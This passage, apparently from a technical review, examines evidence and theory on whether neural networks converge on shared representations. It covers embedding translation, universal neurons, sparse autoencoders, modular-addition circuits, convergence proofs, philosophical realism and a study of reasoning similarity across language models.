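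In a comparison of about 20,000 English words in two older sets of word representations, Word2Vec and FastText, the closest match to a word's relative representation in one set was nearly always the same word in the other. But a word's ten nearest neighbours in one set overlapped only partly with its ten nearest in the other, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.34 to 0.39.

Relative representations avoid one weakness of stitching because they have no trained layer that could rearrange the clusters. But, like stitching, they can make networks that use different cues look alike. If every 7 in the test pictures is green, a shape network and a colour network will both place a new 7 close to the anchors that show 7s, so their relative representations could match. Telling the networks apart would require pictures in which shape and colour conflict.

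### Translating embeddings without paired examples

Both methods so far need the same inputs, or at least matching labels, for the two networks. If the arrangement of representations were distinctive enough, it should be possible to align two models without knowing which representations correspond. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this with text-embedding models in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They ran a million passages through one model and a different million through the other, then gave their system, vec2vec, only the resulting lists of numbers, called embeddings.

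Vec2vec maps each model's embeddings into a shared space and from there into the other model's space. With no correct translations to learn from, its training relies on four constraints:

- A separate network learns to tell translated embeddings from real ones, and the translator learns to make them indistinguishable.
- An embedding mapped into the shared space and back should return unchanged.
- An embedding translated into the other model's space and back should also return unchanged.
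- Two passages should be about as similar after translation as before.

In a test with one pair of models, removing any one component cut the share of passages matched correctly from 91% to zero.

Jha and colleagues evaluated each translation by finding its nearest neighbour among the second model's real embeddings, which included the embedding of the same passage. The results below are for models built on different base models (T5, BERT and RoBERTa), except in the last row, where one of the models is CLIP.

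| Test material | Candidates | Correct passage ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Search queries and Wikipedia answers | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Queries and answers, to or from CLIP | 8,192 | 0–72% |

The result in the first row is some of the strongest evidence for shared structure in this field. Picking one passage out of 8,192 takes more than clusters for ten categories, so the objection to late-layer stitching is much weaker here. The shared structure also made it possible to extract information from an unfamiliar model's embeddings. After vec2vec translated them, a tool for reconstructing text from embeddings recovered some information from as many as 80% of a set of 50 emails, for some pairs of models.

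The other results limit the claim. The translators did poorly on medical records. They had trained only on queries and Wikipedia answers, so they may not have learned that region of the space, or the models may arrange it differently. Translation to and from CLIP failed completely for some models, even though the test used only text. The training was also unstable, and Jha and colleagues report the best of several attempts.

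Shared lineage may explain part of the success. Three of the models were built on BERT and matched one another almost perfectly without translation, probably because they began with the same weights. The figures in the table exclude those pairs. But the remaining models are all transformers, and text-embedding models are trained to place passages with similar meanings close together, so the task may largely explain why the distances between passages are similar across models. Jha and colleagues limit their hypothesis to models with the same objective and type of data.

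Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, tried a much simpler translator on the same models. It works in four steps:

1. Group each model's embeddings into clusters.
2. Match the clusters of one model to those of the other by comparing the similarities among them.
3. Use the matched clusters as anchors, find approximate counterparts for individual passages, and calculate the rotation that best aligns them.
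4. Apply the rotation, find closer counterparts and recalculate, many times over.

The second step is the crucial one. If Sᴬ and Sᴮ are the two tables of similarities between clusters, the program looks for the matching π that maximises

Σᵢⱼ Sᴬ(i, j) × Sᴮ(π(i), π(j))

The sum is largest when clusters that are close together in one model are matched with clusters that are close together in the other. In the six-animal example, maximizing it would tend to pair the tight group of mammals in network A with the tight group in network B, even without labels.

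Dar reports that this method equals or outperforms vec2vec with about 60,000 embeddings instead of two million, and that it runs on an ordinary processor. If a near-rotation is enough to match the two spaces, they must already have roughly the same shape, and vec2vec's flexible neural network did not create the match by bending one to fit the other. However, Dar used the same embedding models, so the result confirms the finding only for those models.

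### Neurons that recur

Two networks can arrange inputs in nearly the same way without having any matching neurons. Suppose one network has a neuron for "animal" and a neuron for "large", while the other has a neuron that responds to the sum of these properties and one that responds to their difference. The second network's arrangement is a rotated and rescaled copy of the first's, so each input has the same neighbours in both, but no neuron in one has a counterpart in the other.

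In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) measured how often neurons match between models. They compared five copies of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, each trained from different starting weights. They ran 100 million tokens through each copy and calculated the correlation between every neuron in one copy and every neuron in another. Only 1–5% of neurons were universal, meaning they consistently responded to the same text as a neuron in the other copies.

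The universal neurons usually had clear interpretations and fell into a few families. Some raised or lowered the model's certainty about the next token. Others predicted that the next token would, or would not, belong to a particular set, and others switched off attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked universal neurons in five GPT-2 models during training. The neurons appeared early, and their number increased steadily, especially in deeper layers. More than 80% of those present at one stage were still universal at the next. Disabling universal neurons made the models' predictions significantly worse, and disabling those in the first layer had a disproportionate effect.

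The 1–5% figure comes from comparing models of the same design that were meant to differ only in their starting weights, which makes matches easier to find. Models from different companies might share even fewer neurons. But the figure is a poor estimate of how much the models have in common, because two models can both represent a property without either having a separate neuron for it.

### Features and the tools that find them

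Many researchers suspect that networks store more features than they have neurons, by representing each feature as a pattern across many neurons. This is called superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these features from the activations. It converts a layer's activations, a, into a much longer list, z, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. A common version trains it to minimise

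‖a − D(z)‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|, where z = E(a)

E is the encoder and D is the decoder. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using too many features at once. The number λ sets the balance between them. If the method works, each entry of z represents one recognisable feature, such as legal language or the name of a city.

If sparse autoencoders reliably found the features a model uses, researchers could compare models by comparing their lists of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by repeating the extraction on a single model. In one case, they trained two autoencoders, each with about 131,000 features, on the same layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random starting weights. Just 30% of the features appeared in both.

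The same problem appeared in three language models, with two datasets and several kinds of autoencoder. But autoencoders trained with a penalty like the one above were more consistent than a newer kind that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features for each input.

This makes comparisons between models hard to interpret. If two extractions from one model share 30% of their features, a 30% overlap between two models is no evidence that the models differ. Researchers would first need to measure the overlap between repeated extractions from each model, then compare the overlap between models with that baseline. Features that recur in every extraction and in several models would be better candidates for shared structure than features found in only one extraction.

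Repetition can't solve the problem of features that always occur together in the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that an autoencoder that learns only by reconstruction can't reliably separate such features without further assumptions. If every passage about the Eiffel Tower in the data also mentioned Paris, one combined feature would reconstruct the activations as well as two. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a list of features is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but that researchers shouldn't treat it as a complete inventory of what the model uses.

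### Two ways to add on a clock

A circuit is a group of connected neurons that carries out part of a computation. Circuits in large language models are hard to identify with confidence, so researchers have studied small networks trained on simple mathematics. They often use modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a twelve-hour clock, so that 8 + 6 = 2.

Small transformers often solve this by placing the numbers on a circle. Each number a becomes the point (cos ka, sin ka), where k sets the angle between neighbouring numbers. With twelve numbers and k = 30°, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Networks can then compute the answer from these points in at least two ways.

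The Clock algorithm adds the angles. The sum is 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. The network does this by multiplying the coordinates, using the identity

cos(k(a + b)) = cos ka cos kb − sin ka sin kb

and the corresponding one for the sine. It then scores every possible answer c by cos(k(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

Zhong and colleagues described an alternative, which they named the Pizza algorithm, in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). It begins by averaging the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The average of 8 and 6 lies midway between them, in the direction of 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, so the answer is again 2. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out the resulting score:

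score(c) = |cos(k(a − b)/2)| × cos(k(a + b − c))

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre of the circle, and the second is the Clock's score. The first depends on how far apart the two numbers are. For 8 and 6 it is 0.87. For 8 and 3, which are nearly opposite each other, it is only 0.26, so the correct answer barely stands out.

Networks make up for this by using several circles with different spacings, or frequencies. If k is 150° instead of 30°, 8 moves to 120° and 3 to 90°, which is close enough to raise the factor to 0.97. Adding the scores from several circles gives a clear answer even for pairs that would produce almost no signal on one of them.

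Two networks can therefore have the same accuracy but use different algorithms. Which algorithm a network learns can depend on details that seem minor. Zhong and colleagues found that the learned algorithm switched sharply between Clock and Pizza as they varied the network's width and attention strength. Many networks ran several imperfect copies of Pizza at once, and a single network could also use both algorithms.

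Architecture also affects how many frequencies a network uses. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work in which one-layer transformers used far fewer frequencies than one-layer networks without attention. For modular addition with n numbers, the networks without attention used all the distinct frequencies available, which is n/2 rounded down. One study of one-layer transformers found only three to eight.

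The same review describes a disagreement about a related task, combining permutations (ways of reordering a list). Chughtai and colleagues had proposed that networks use a single general algorithm for both this task and modular addition. Another team trained networks on permutations under the same conditions, examined their weights and found a different kind of circuit. Researchers can therefore disagree about which algorithm a small network has learned, even when they can see every weight.

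By that point, according to the review, the idea that networks learn universal circuits seemed untenable. The 2025 paper nevertheless argues for a universal algorithm at a more abstract level. The two positions are compatible. Clock and Pizza both begin by placing numbers on circles and end by scoring each answer according to its angle, but they combine the points differently in between. A description covers both only if it leaves out that middle step.

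This is a small example of the jade problem. Two networks could represent the numbers almost identically, and score highly on any similarity measure applied to that layer, yet produce their answers by different mechanisms. Their errors might also differ. A Pizza network with too few frequencies should be least certain about numbers on opposite sides of its circles, while a Clock network does not have this weakness.

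### How much of the organisation recurs

The case for a shared overall organisation is strongest among text-embedding models, whose spaces nearly match after a rotation. But these models are trained directly to arrange texts by meaning, and the match is much weaker on medical records. Early layers can be swapped easily between image networks. Later layers are harder to swap, and success with them may only reflect well-separated categories. Only a small share of individual neurons recurs, even between models with the same design.

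However, the task alone doesn't explain what recurs. Bansal and colleagues trained a network only to tell animals from objects such as ships and trucks. When the first half of its layers replaced those of a network that distinguished ten categories, they worked as well as the originals. Telling animals from objects doesn't require learning what separates a ship from a truck, so those layers had learned more than the labels required. The extra structure may come from the pictures or from the shared design. But layers trained on completely random labels did not transfer as well, so the structure also depends on what the network learns to do.

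Modular addition shows that a task can also leave much of a model's solution undetermined. Because the numbers wrap around, a circle is a natural way to represent them, but either algorithm gives the right sums.

The evidence therefore suggests that networks share only part of what they learn, including general-purpose early layers, broad relations among inputs and a few recognisable neurons. How far a finding about one network applies to another depends on which of these it concerns. Someone who has worked out how one small transformer adds can reasonably look for circles in the next one, but would have to check how the new model combines the points.

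## Theoretical arguments for and against convergence

Networks can solve the same task in different ways, as the Clock and Pizza networks do, so similarity between models needs an explanation. Some researchers argue that the tasks, the world or the training process push models toward one representation. Others have proved that good performance alone does not have this effect.

### Three pressures toward a shared representation

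Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. The first is the number of tasks a network must perform. A network that only has to tell animals from vehicles can represent dogs and wolves identically, but one that also has to name species, estimate weights and predict habitats cannot. Each new task rules out some representations, so fewer remain that suit all the tasks. Huh and colleagues connect this to what Cao and Yamins call the contravariance principle, that hard goals have fewer solutions than easy ones. Predicting the next piece of a text is a hard goal because it can require grammar, geography or arithmetic, depending on the text.

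The argument shows that the number of solutions shrinks, but not that the remaining ones resemble one another. If a new task eliminates 90% of a million possible representations, the remaining 100,000 could still differ greatly. Ciernik and colleagues found that good models often differed in their representations even of the varied photographs in ImageNet. Huh and colleagues also limit the argument to systems that perform many tasks. They accept that a program for predicting protein structures may share little with one that keeps a car in its lane.

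One argument for convergence is that networks should become more similar as they get larger. If one representation is best for a given objective, small networks may be unable to express it, so two of them can settle on different approximations. Larger networks can get closer to the best representation and therefore closer to each other. This argument holds only if there is a single best representation and training finds it. A larger network can also fit the same data in many more ways, so extra capacity could just as easily produce more variety.

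Huh and colleagues answer that objection with their third pressure, a bias toward simplicity. Deep networks tend to find simple fits to their data, and Huh and colleagues hypothesize that larger networks have a stronger tendency to do so. Some of this bias comes from deliberate measures such as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and some seems to come from training itself. But work on linear networks, described below, shows that different kinds of simplicity can favour different representations.

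### What a contrastive learner recovers

The three pressures suggest that models might agree, but not what they would agree on. Huh and colleagues offer a mathematical answer for contrastive learners, which are networks that learn to tell whether two observations belong together. The derivation has five steps:

1. The world is a sequence of separate events. A sensor turns each event into an observation, such as a picture or a word, and never gives two different events the same observation.
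2. Let P(a, b) be the probability that a pair of observations from the same short stretch of time consists of a and b. Let P(a) and P(b) be how often each occurs overall.
3. The learner receives pairs of observations. A share p of them come from the same stretch of time, and the rest are random combinations. By Bayes' rule, the best possible estimate of the log odds that a and b belong together is

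log [p P(a, b) / ((1 − p) P(a) P(b))] = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + log [p / (1 − p)]

4. The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of a and b. It is positive if they occur together more often than chance would predict and negative if they do so less often. The second term is the same for every pair.
5. The learner makes its estimate by multiplying the two representations number by number and adding up the products, written ⟨f(a), f(b)⟩. A perfect learner therefore has

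⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = PMI(a, b) + c

where c is a constant. Similarity between representations then equals PMI, apart from the constant. Because every event has its own picture and its own word, the probabilities are the same in both forms. A picture learner and a word learner therefore arrive at the same table of similarities without ever meeting each other's data. The fifth step needs one further condition, because not every table of numbers can be a table of such products. Huh and colleagues prove that it can if the probabilities vary smoothly enough.

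An invented example with three events shows how this works. Suppose that someone sees penguins, seals and robins, and that 32 pairs of sightings close together in time break down as follows:

| | Penguin | Seal | Robin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penguin | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Seal | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Robin | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |

If sightings were independent, penguin followed by seal would account for 8 × 8 / 32 = 2 of the pairs. The actual number is 3, so the PMI is log₂(3/2), or 0.58. For penguin and robin, the expected number is 8 × 16 / 32 = 4 and the actual number is 1, so the PMI is log₂(1/4), or −2. A perfect picture learner therefore represents penguins as much more like seals than like robins. A word learner with the words "penguin", "seal" and "robin" does the same.

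Now suppose that the captions use "bird" for both penguins and robins. Merging their rows and columns gives this table:

| | Bird | Seal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| Seal | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The number of bird and seal pairs expected by chance is 24 × 8 / 32 = 6, so their PMI is log₂(4/6), or −0.58. The PMI of "bird" with itself is log₂(20/18), or 0.15. For the word learner, a penguin is identical to a robin and unlike a seal, while for the picture learner it is closer to the seal. No constant can make the two learners' similarities match, and neither can more training, because both learners are already perfect. The result therefore requires observations that distinguish every event.

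Real captions and photographs don't meet this requirement. Huh and colleagues suggest a limit on alignment in such cases but don't prove it. The derivation also covers only contrastive learners, although they cite work suggesting that models trained by prediction learn similar relations.

They tested the idea on colours. For pictures, they calculated the PMI of colours that appeared within four pixels of each other in CIFAR-10 photographs. For language, they used models' representations of sentences containing 20 colour words. Both produced roughly the same layout as a standard map of how people perceive colour. The match is suggestive, but it covers only 20 colours, and the researchers rotated, rescaled and sometimes reflected each layout to fit the map before comparing them.

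### Natural abstractions

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has a related proposal that does not depend on any particular learner. Under his natural abstraction hypothesis, the physical world has compact summaries useful for prediction, and many kinds of mind or machine will find roughly the same ones. For example, the temperature of a gas summarizes the motions of a vast number of molecules.

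Wentworth's mathematical version concerns natural latents. A natural latent is a summary of a system's parts that meets two conditions: anyone can work it out from either part alone, and once someone knows it, one part gives no further information about another. An example is the bias of a bent coin that is tossed 2,000 times, with the tosses split into two halves. The bias approximately meets both conditions, because either half gives a close estimate of it, and someone who already knows it learns nothing about one half from the other.

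These conditions guarantee that two observers can translate between their summaries. Suppose Ann's summary can be worked out from either half of the tosses, and the two halves are independent given Ben's summary. If Ben's summary left Ann's uncertain, someone who knew Ben's could work out Ann's from the first half and so learn something more about the second half. That contradicts the independence, so Ben's summary must determine Ann's.

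The theorem applies only where natural latents exist. The hypothesis still needs evidence that they are common, which may depend on how an observer divides a system into parts. Translation is also a weaker relation than similarity. Two networks could both encode the temperature of a gas but arrange its states so differently that few states had the same neighbours in both networks.

### What a model's outputs reveal about its representations

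If two models give the same answers, mathematicians can sometimes prove that their representations match. Results of this kind are called identifiability theorems. Roeder and colleagues (2021) helped to develop one for a broad class of networks that includes classifiers and language models, and Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, restate it. These networks give an input x a representation f(x) and each possible answer y a vector g(y). The probability of an answer depends on the product of the two. Comparing each answer with a fixed reference answer y₀ gives

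log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀))

If two models assign exactly the same probabilities, the left side is the same for both, so the right side is too. With enough varied answers, there are enough equations to solve for one model's representation in terms of the other's:

f(x) = A f′(x)

Here A is a matrix representing a reversible linear transformation. The theorem requires more answers than dimensions, and enough variety among the inputs and answers. GPT-2 has about 50,000 possible tokens, but its representations have at most thousands of dimensions, so Nielsen and colleagues consider the condition easy to meet.

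The guarantee covers only the last representation before the output. Even there, the two models' representations can differ by a stretch in one direction, which can lower neighbour, CKA and RSA scores. The guarantee also assumes that the two models give exactly the same probabilities, which no two separately trained models do.

Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can give nearly equal probabilities and still have very different representations. For example, two classifiers might both be 99.99% sure that a photograph shows a dog, while one gives most of the remaining probability to "wolf" and the other gives it to "jellyfish". Their outputs are almost the same, but the first represents dogs beside wolves and the second represents them beside jellyfish. The proof constructs such pairs by rearranging the clusters and lengthening the answer vectors, which makes both models more confident.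 In one simulation, as the length rose from 3 to 18, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. A score that is 1 for linearly related representations never rose above 0.001.

A similar rearrangement occurred in networks trained on CIFAR-10. In one network, trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another, between cars and horses, although the two performed about equally well. These networks had only two dimensions for arranging ten categories, which makes such rearrangements more likely. Their probabilities also differed noticeably, with a divergence of about 1.1, so they illustrate the mechanism of the proof more than the near-equality it describes.

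The same work also introduces a stricter measure based on logarithms of probabilities, which is sensitive to whether a model gives an unlikely answer one chance in a thousand or one in a billion. If two models are close enough on this measure, their representations must be similar. The probabilities two models assign to wrong answers can therefore be better evidence of shared structure than their agreement on the right one. In a small artificial task, wider networks were closer on this measure and had more similar representations, which gives some support to the argument from capacity.

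### Same function, different representation

Even identical outputs leave the earlier layers free. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study the simplest network with a hidden layer, which multiplies its input by one table of weights, W₁, and the result by another, W₂. For any reversible transformation Q,

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁

If a linear network's first layer W₁ is multiplied by an invertible matrix Q and the next layer compensates with Q⁻¹, the outputs stay the same, but the hidden representation changes from W₁x to QW₁x. For example, Q could multiply one neuron's activation by 100 while the next layer divides it by 100. Distances between the hidden representations of different inputs would then depend almost entirely on that neuron. Braun and colleagues describe all the solutions to a task in such networks and show that many allow nearly any hidden arrangement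 that keeps the necessary information. In one solution, the representations of the training items form the outline of an elephant. Two networks can also share a hidden representation and use it to compute different things.

They then asked which further requirements would remove this freedom.

| Requirement | Does it fix how the inputs relate to one another? |
|---|---|
| Correct outputs on the training data | no |
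| Low error on new data | no |
| Tolerance of noise in the inputs | no |
| Tolerance of noise in the weights | yes |
| The smallest possible weights | yes |

Noise in the weights causes an error that grows with ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², where X is the matrix of inputs, W₁X the hidden activations and W₂ the output weights. A network that is robust to this noise must keep both small, and only one arrangement does that, apart from its rotations and reflections.

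More realistic networks also have some freedom to change their representations without changing their outputs. Braun and colleagues trained a nonlinear network to recognise handwritten digits, then altered it until its representations of 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. It still classified every training image as before. They also added redundant neurons to trained networks or rescaled existing ones without changing any output. These altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals when the researchers added noise to the weights.

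These results show that unusual representations are possible, but not that ordinary training produces them. If models that solve the same problem still have similar representations, something other than their function must explain the similarity. Braun and colleagues suggest that it could come from tolerance of noise in the weights or from training that favors small weights.

### A proof of perfect convergence

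One theorem traces convergence to the training method. It first appeared in *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), and Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, explain it step by step. They also study linear networks, where most of the perfect solutions don't match one another, for the reason Braun and colleagues give. But stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, updates the weights in steps of finite size from small random samples of the data. To a first approximation, it minimises

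average error + η × average ‖∇ℓ‖²

Here η is the step size, and ‖∇ℓ‖² is the squared size of the loss gradient for a single example. Among solutions with the same error, training therefore tends toward those where these gradients are smallest. Ziyin and Chuang prove that in such a solution every layer of one network matches every layer of the other, apart from rotation and scale, even if the networks differ in width and depth.

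The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The trained layers are linear, although each network can also have fixed linear layers before and after them.
- The two networks' inputs are reversible linear transformations of the same data, so neither has information that the other lacks.
- Both networks learn the same target, and errors in the training labels don't depend on the input.
- Both networks reach a best solution of the combined objective as the step size shrinks toward zero.

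Relaxing these assumptions can break the match. It breaks when one input contains information the other lacks, or when the labels are transformed. The prediction about labels is a problem for comparisons between image and language models, which learn from quite different targets, although Ziyin and Chuang note that no experiment had yet confirmed it. If the training steps are infinitely small from the outset, the extra term disappears and the networks keep permanent traces of their different starting weights.

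Weight decay also breaks the match. This is a problem for the simplicity argument, because Huh and colleagues list weight decay among the sources of simplicity. The result is compatible with Braun and colleagues' finding that the smallest possible weights fix a single arrangement, because that arrangement depends on the form of the inputs. Suppose that two networks learn from people's heights and body weights, but one receives the heights in metres and the other in centimetres. Weight decay can lead them to different representations of the same people. In Braun and colleagues' formulas, the arrangement that best tolerates noise in the network's weights doesn't depend on the choice of units.

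Ziyin and Chuang point out that none of the three pressures explains their result. The competing solutions all compute the same function in networks of the same capacity, so the training method selects between them. The theorem is valuable because it shows that convergence can have a cause nobody had proposed. But it predicts that all layers will be alike, whereas the layers of the image networks that Kornblith and colleagues compared were clearly distinguishable. The middle layers do little of the computation in the linear case, but most of it in a real network.

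### Fractured and entangled representations

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, doubt that better performance brings better representations. Their evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single image by taking a pixel's position and returning its colour. Every neuron responds to every position, so researchers can also draw each neuron's responses as an image and see how the network builds the picture.

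On the website Picbreeder, visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, with no target in mind. One network that came from this process draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent to train other networks to draw the same skull, and found that their internal representations were very different. The Picbreeder network had largely separate parts for separate features of the image. In the trained networks, the representation was fractured, meaning that disconnected pieces handled what should have been one feature, and entangled, meaning that features that should have been independent affected one another. Adjusting weights also varied meaningful features of the picture much more effectively in the Picbreeder network than in the trained ones.

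Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that conventional training toward a fixed objective tends to produce fractured entangled representations, perhaps even in large language models. A language model might do arithmetic with one mechanism in calculus problems and another in physics problems, so improving the first would not help the second. They present this as a possibility to investigate. A network that draws one skull is very different from a language model, and they don't claim that every use of stochastic gradient descent has the same effect.

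The hypothesis does not directly contradict convergence, because networks trained in the same way could all be fractured and still arrange their inputs alike. But it challenges the further claim that their shared structure is a good model of the world. It also suggests that some of the similarity among existing models may come from their common training method, and that a system produced by open-ended search might not resemble them in the same way.

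### What models would be converging on

On the Platonic reading, models are approaching a representation of the probabilities of events in the world. Huh and colleagues compare training data to the shadows in Plato's cave and the world to whatever casts them. Their derivation supports a weaker claim, because pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures only how often pairs of events occur close together. PMI is symmetric, so a learner would find that lightning and thunder go together but not which comes first or which causes the other. Huh and colleagues present PMI as only one candidate for the shared representation, and they allow an "event" to be just a label linking different observations, with no further physical meaning.

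The derivation also can't distinguish structure in the world from structure in the data. The penguins and seals in the example could have been together in Antarctica or in neighbouring zoo enclosures, and the same counts would produce the same representations. Models trained on zoo photographs and captions could therefore have perfectly matching representations of a regularity that results from how zoos house animals.

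*Reality and Practice*, a paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, accepts both the evidence for convergence and the mathematics, but argues that the mathematics concerns only relations among representations and that Plato's ideal reality is an optional addition. It offers an alternative based on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, in which categories are useful compressions whose members resemble one another in overlapping ways, and pictures and words correspond because people use them together in a physical world that limits what they can do. On this view, models would be converging on the way people use pictures and words at one moment in history.

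The relational reading can be tested because human practice changes. Writers once classed whales as fish. A language model trained only on their books might place whales near cod, while one trained on modern text would place them near dolphins. If the shared structure comes from human practice, adding more books from the same period should not change where the model places whales. The reading is harder to square with the materials models that reproduced the trends of the periodic table. People chose which materials to study, but their habits don't determine how atoms attract one another. The world may therefore account for more of the agreement between models in some fields than in others.

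The linear-structure account of 2026 is more specific about what models share. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* proposes that every object has a short list of attributes and that a model represents the object by adding up directions for them:

f(X) = A(Z ⊙ M) + noise

Z uses ones and zeros to mark which attributes object X has, and is the same for every model. M gives a particular model's weight for each attribute, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and A contains the model's own direction for each attribute. If those directions are nearly at right angles, two objects are similar mainly to the extent that they share attributes. Strong models should then place the same objects close together, though differences in M change the exact distances. Surveys found roughly this pattern.

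The paper's main evidence is that image and language models often agreed more closely when compared on features extracted by sparse autoencoders than on their original activations. Since two autoencoders trained on the same model can find different features, this supports a shared sparse structure more than it supports any particular list of attributes. The account also doesn't specify where the attributes come from. The equation has the same form for "has feathers", which looks like a fact about penguins, and "popular with zoo visitors", which depends on people.

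Philosophers have had a similar argument about science. Convergent realists hold that successive theories get closer to the truth, and Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. Larry Laudan replied in 1981 that many successful theories had been wrong about what exists. Physicists once explained heat by a fluid called caloric and light by waves in an ether, but neither exists. By the same reasoning, accurate predictions don't show that a network has the right model of the world, and several accurate networks could all be wrong in the same way.

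*Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) describes John Worrall's argument that mathematical structure tends to survive a change of theory even when the supposed entities do not. For instance, physicists kept Augustin Fresnel's equations for reflected light after they abandoned the ether. This argument is the basis of structural realism, the view that science discovers structures that exist in nature. Its rival, structural idealism, treats structures as constructs that people impose on experience to organise and predict it.

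Structural realism fits the evidence from AI better than realism about entities does, because similarity scores measure only relations. But Worrall's argument for structural realism relies on structures that survived new experiments and rival theories. Most of the compared models have faced much less varied tests, and a structure they share could come from web pages they were all trained on.

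## Similarity in reasoning, preferences and character

Most of the similarity described so far is in how models encode their inputs. Members of a rational kind would need to share more than that, because encoding a question is only the first step in reasoning about it. Researchers have also compared how models represent reasoning problems, which mistakes they make, what they prefer and what character they present.

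### Representations of reasoning problems

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, asked whether language models that represent problems alike also reason alike. They tested 16 models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. The main comparisons used 14 of these models, which form 91 pairs, and the two largest served as a check. Each model received 800 problems, 200 each on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. For each problem, they recorded the activations at the last token of the question, before the model began to answer.

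| Comparison | CKA | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that most models failed or most solved | 0.897 (failed) | 0.830 (solved) |
| Layers before or after the "decision" | 0.875 (before) | 0.274 (after) |
| Untrained or trained models | 0.864 (untrained) | 0.612 (trained) |

Usama and Chang conclude that models take in a problem in similar ways but solve it differently. The figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem.

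The researchers used plain linear CKA and did not correct it for layer width. There were 201 problems that at most four of the 14 models solved and 224 that at least ten solved, while the models' layers have well over a thousand neurons. For two unrelated layers of d uncorrelated neurons each and n inputs, the expected CKA is about

d / (d + n)

With 2,000 neurons, the chance level is 0.91 for 201 problems and 0.90 for 224. Neurons in real models are correlated, which lowers the chance level, but measuring by how much would require null calibration. Scores of 0.897 and 0.830 are therefore not good evidence of strong agreement on either set.

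Width is less likely to explain the difference between the two sets, because the sets are almost the same size. The neighbour score, which width barely affects, was also higher for the hard problems (0.645 against 0.584). The mix of subjects is a bigger concern. CKA was higher for hard problems by 0.110 in science, 0.084 for misconceptions and only 0.007 for common sense, but lower by 0.122 in mathematics. These four differences average 0.02, much less than the 0.067 for all subjects together. If the hard set has a different mix of subjects, some of that 0.067 could come from models separating mathematics from science problems in similar ways.

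Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics is an exception because arithmetic has few correct methods, so successful models have to resemble one another. They proposed this after seeing the result, and the Clock and Pizza networks show that even addition can have more than one method. For the other subjects, they suggest that hard problems make a model spread its attention more evenly over the text, which limits how much models can differ. Attention was more evenly spread on harder problems in all six models they checked, but the correlation was moderate and doesn't establish the cause.

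The drop from 0.875 to 0.274 is larger and more consistent, exceeding 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. It also fits the finding that late layers are harder to stitch together than early ones. But Usama and Chang defined the decision as the layer where a simple classifier could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly, and the model may not have chosen an answer by then. They also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers and don't explain how that fits with 0.274 for the layers after the decision. And since all the activations come from the end of the question, we can learn nothing from even the later layers about the steps a model goes on to write.

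The result for untrained models shows that shared design and shared inputs can produce high similarity without learning. The neighbour score gave the same ordering, with 0.592 for untrained models and 0.435 for trained ones. Usama and Chang infer that training makes models less similar, and that the remaining similarity comes from their shared design and data. The second inference doesn't follow, because untrained models might group problems by length and wording, and training might replace that arrangement with a different one that models also share, though less completely. Comparing trained models with untrained ones would help to settle this, since scores far below 0.612 would mean that much of the similarity among trained models is learned.

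Usama and Chang also trained a classifier on one model's activations to predict which problems that model would get right, then applied it to another model. It was 66% accurate, only about three percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome (62.9%). Shuffling the labels gave 55%. Usama and Chang don't explain how a classifier built for one model's neurons works on a model with a different number of them.

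Removing the activations that the classifier relied on changed 1.5% of answers in one test and 5.5% in a larger one. The researchers infer that models share information about correctness but hardly use it. A simpler explanation is that the classifier detected how hard a problem was. A model can contain information about a problem's difficulty that doesn't help it find the answer.

Shared post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, does not seem to cause the difference between hard and easy problems. Four models without post-training showed a larger difference, with scores of 0.962 and 0.827. Shared training text could still be a source of the overall similarity, because the study did not vary it.

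### Shared mistakes

Correct answers reveal little about whether models reason alike, since there may be many ways to reach them. Mistakes are more informative because a question usually has several wrong answers, so models can differ in which one they give.

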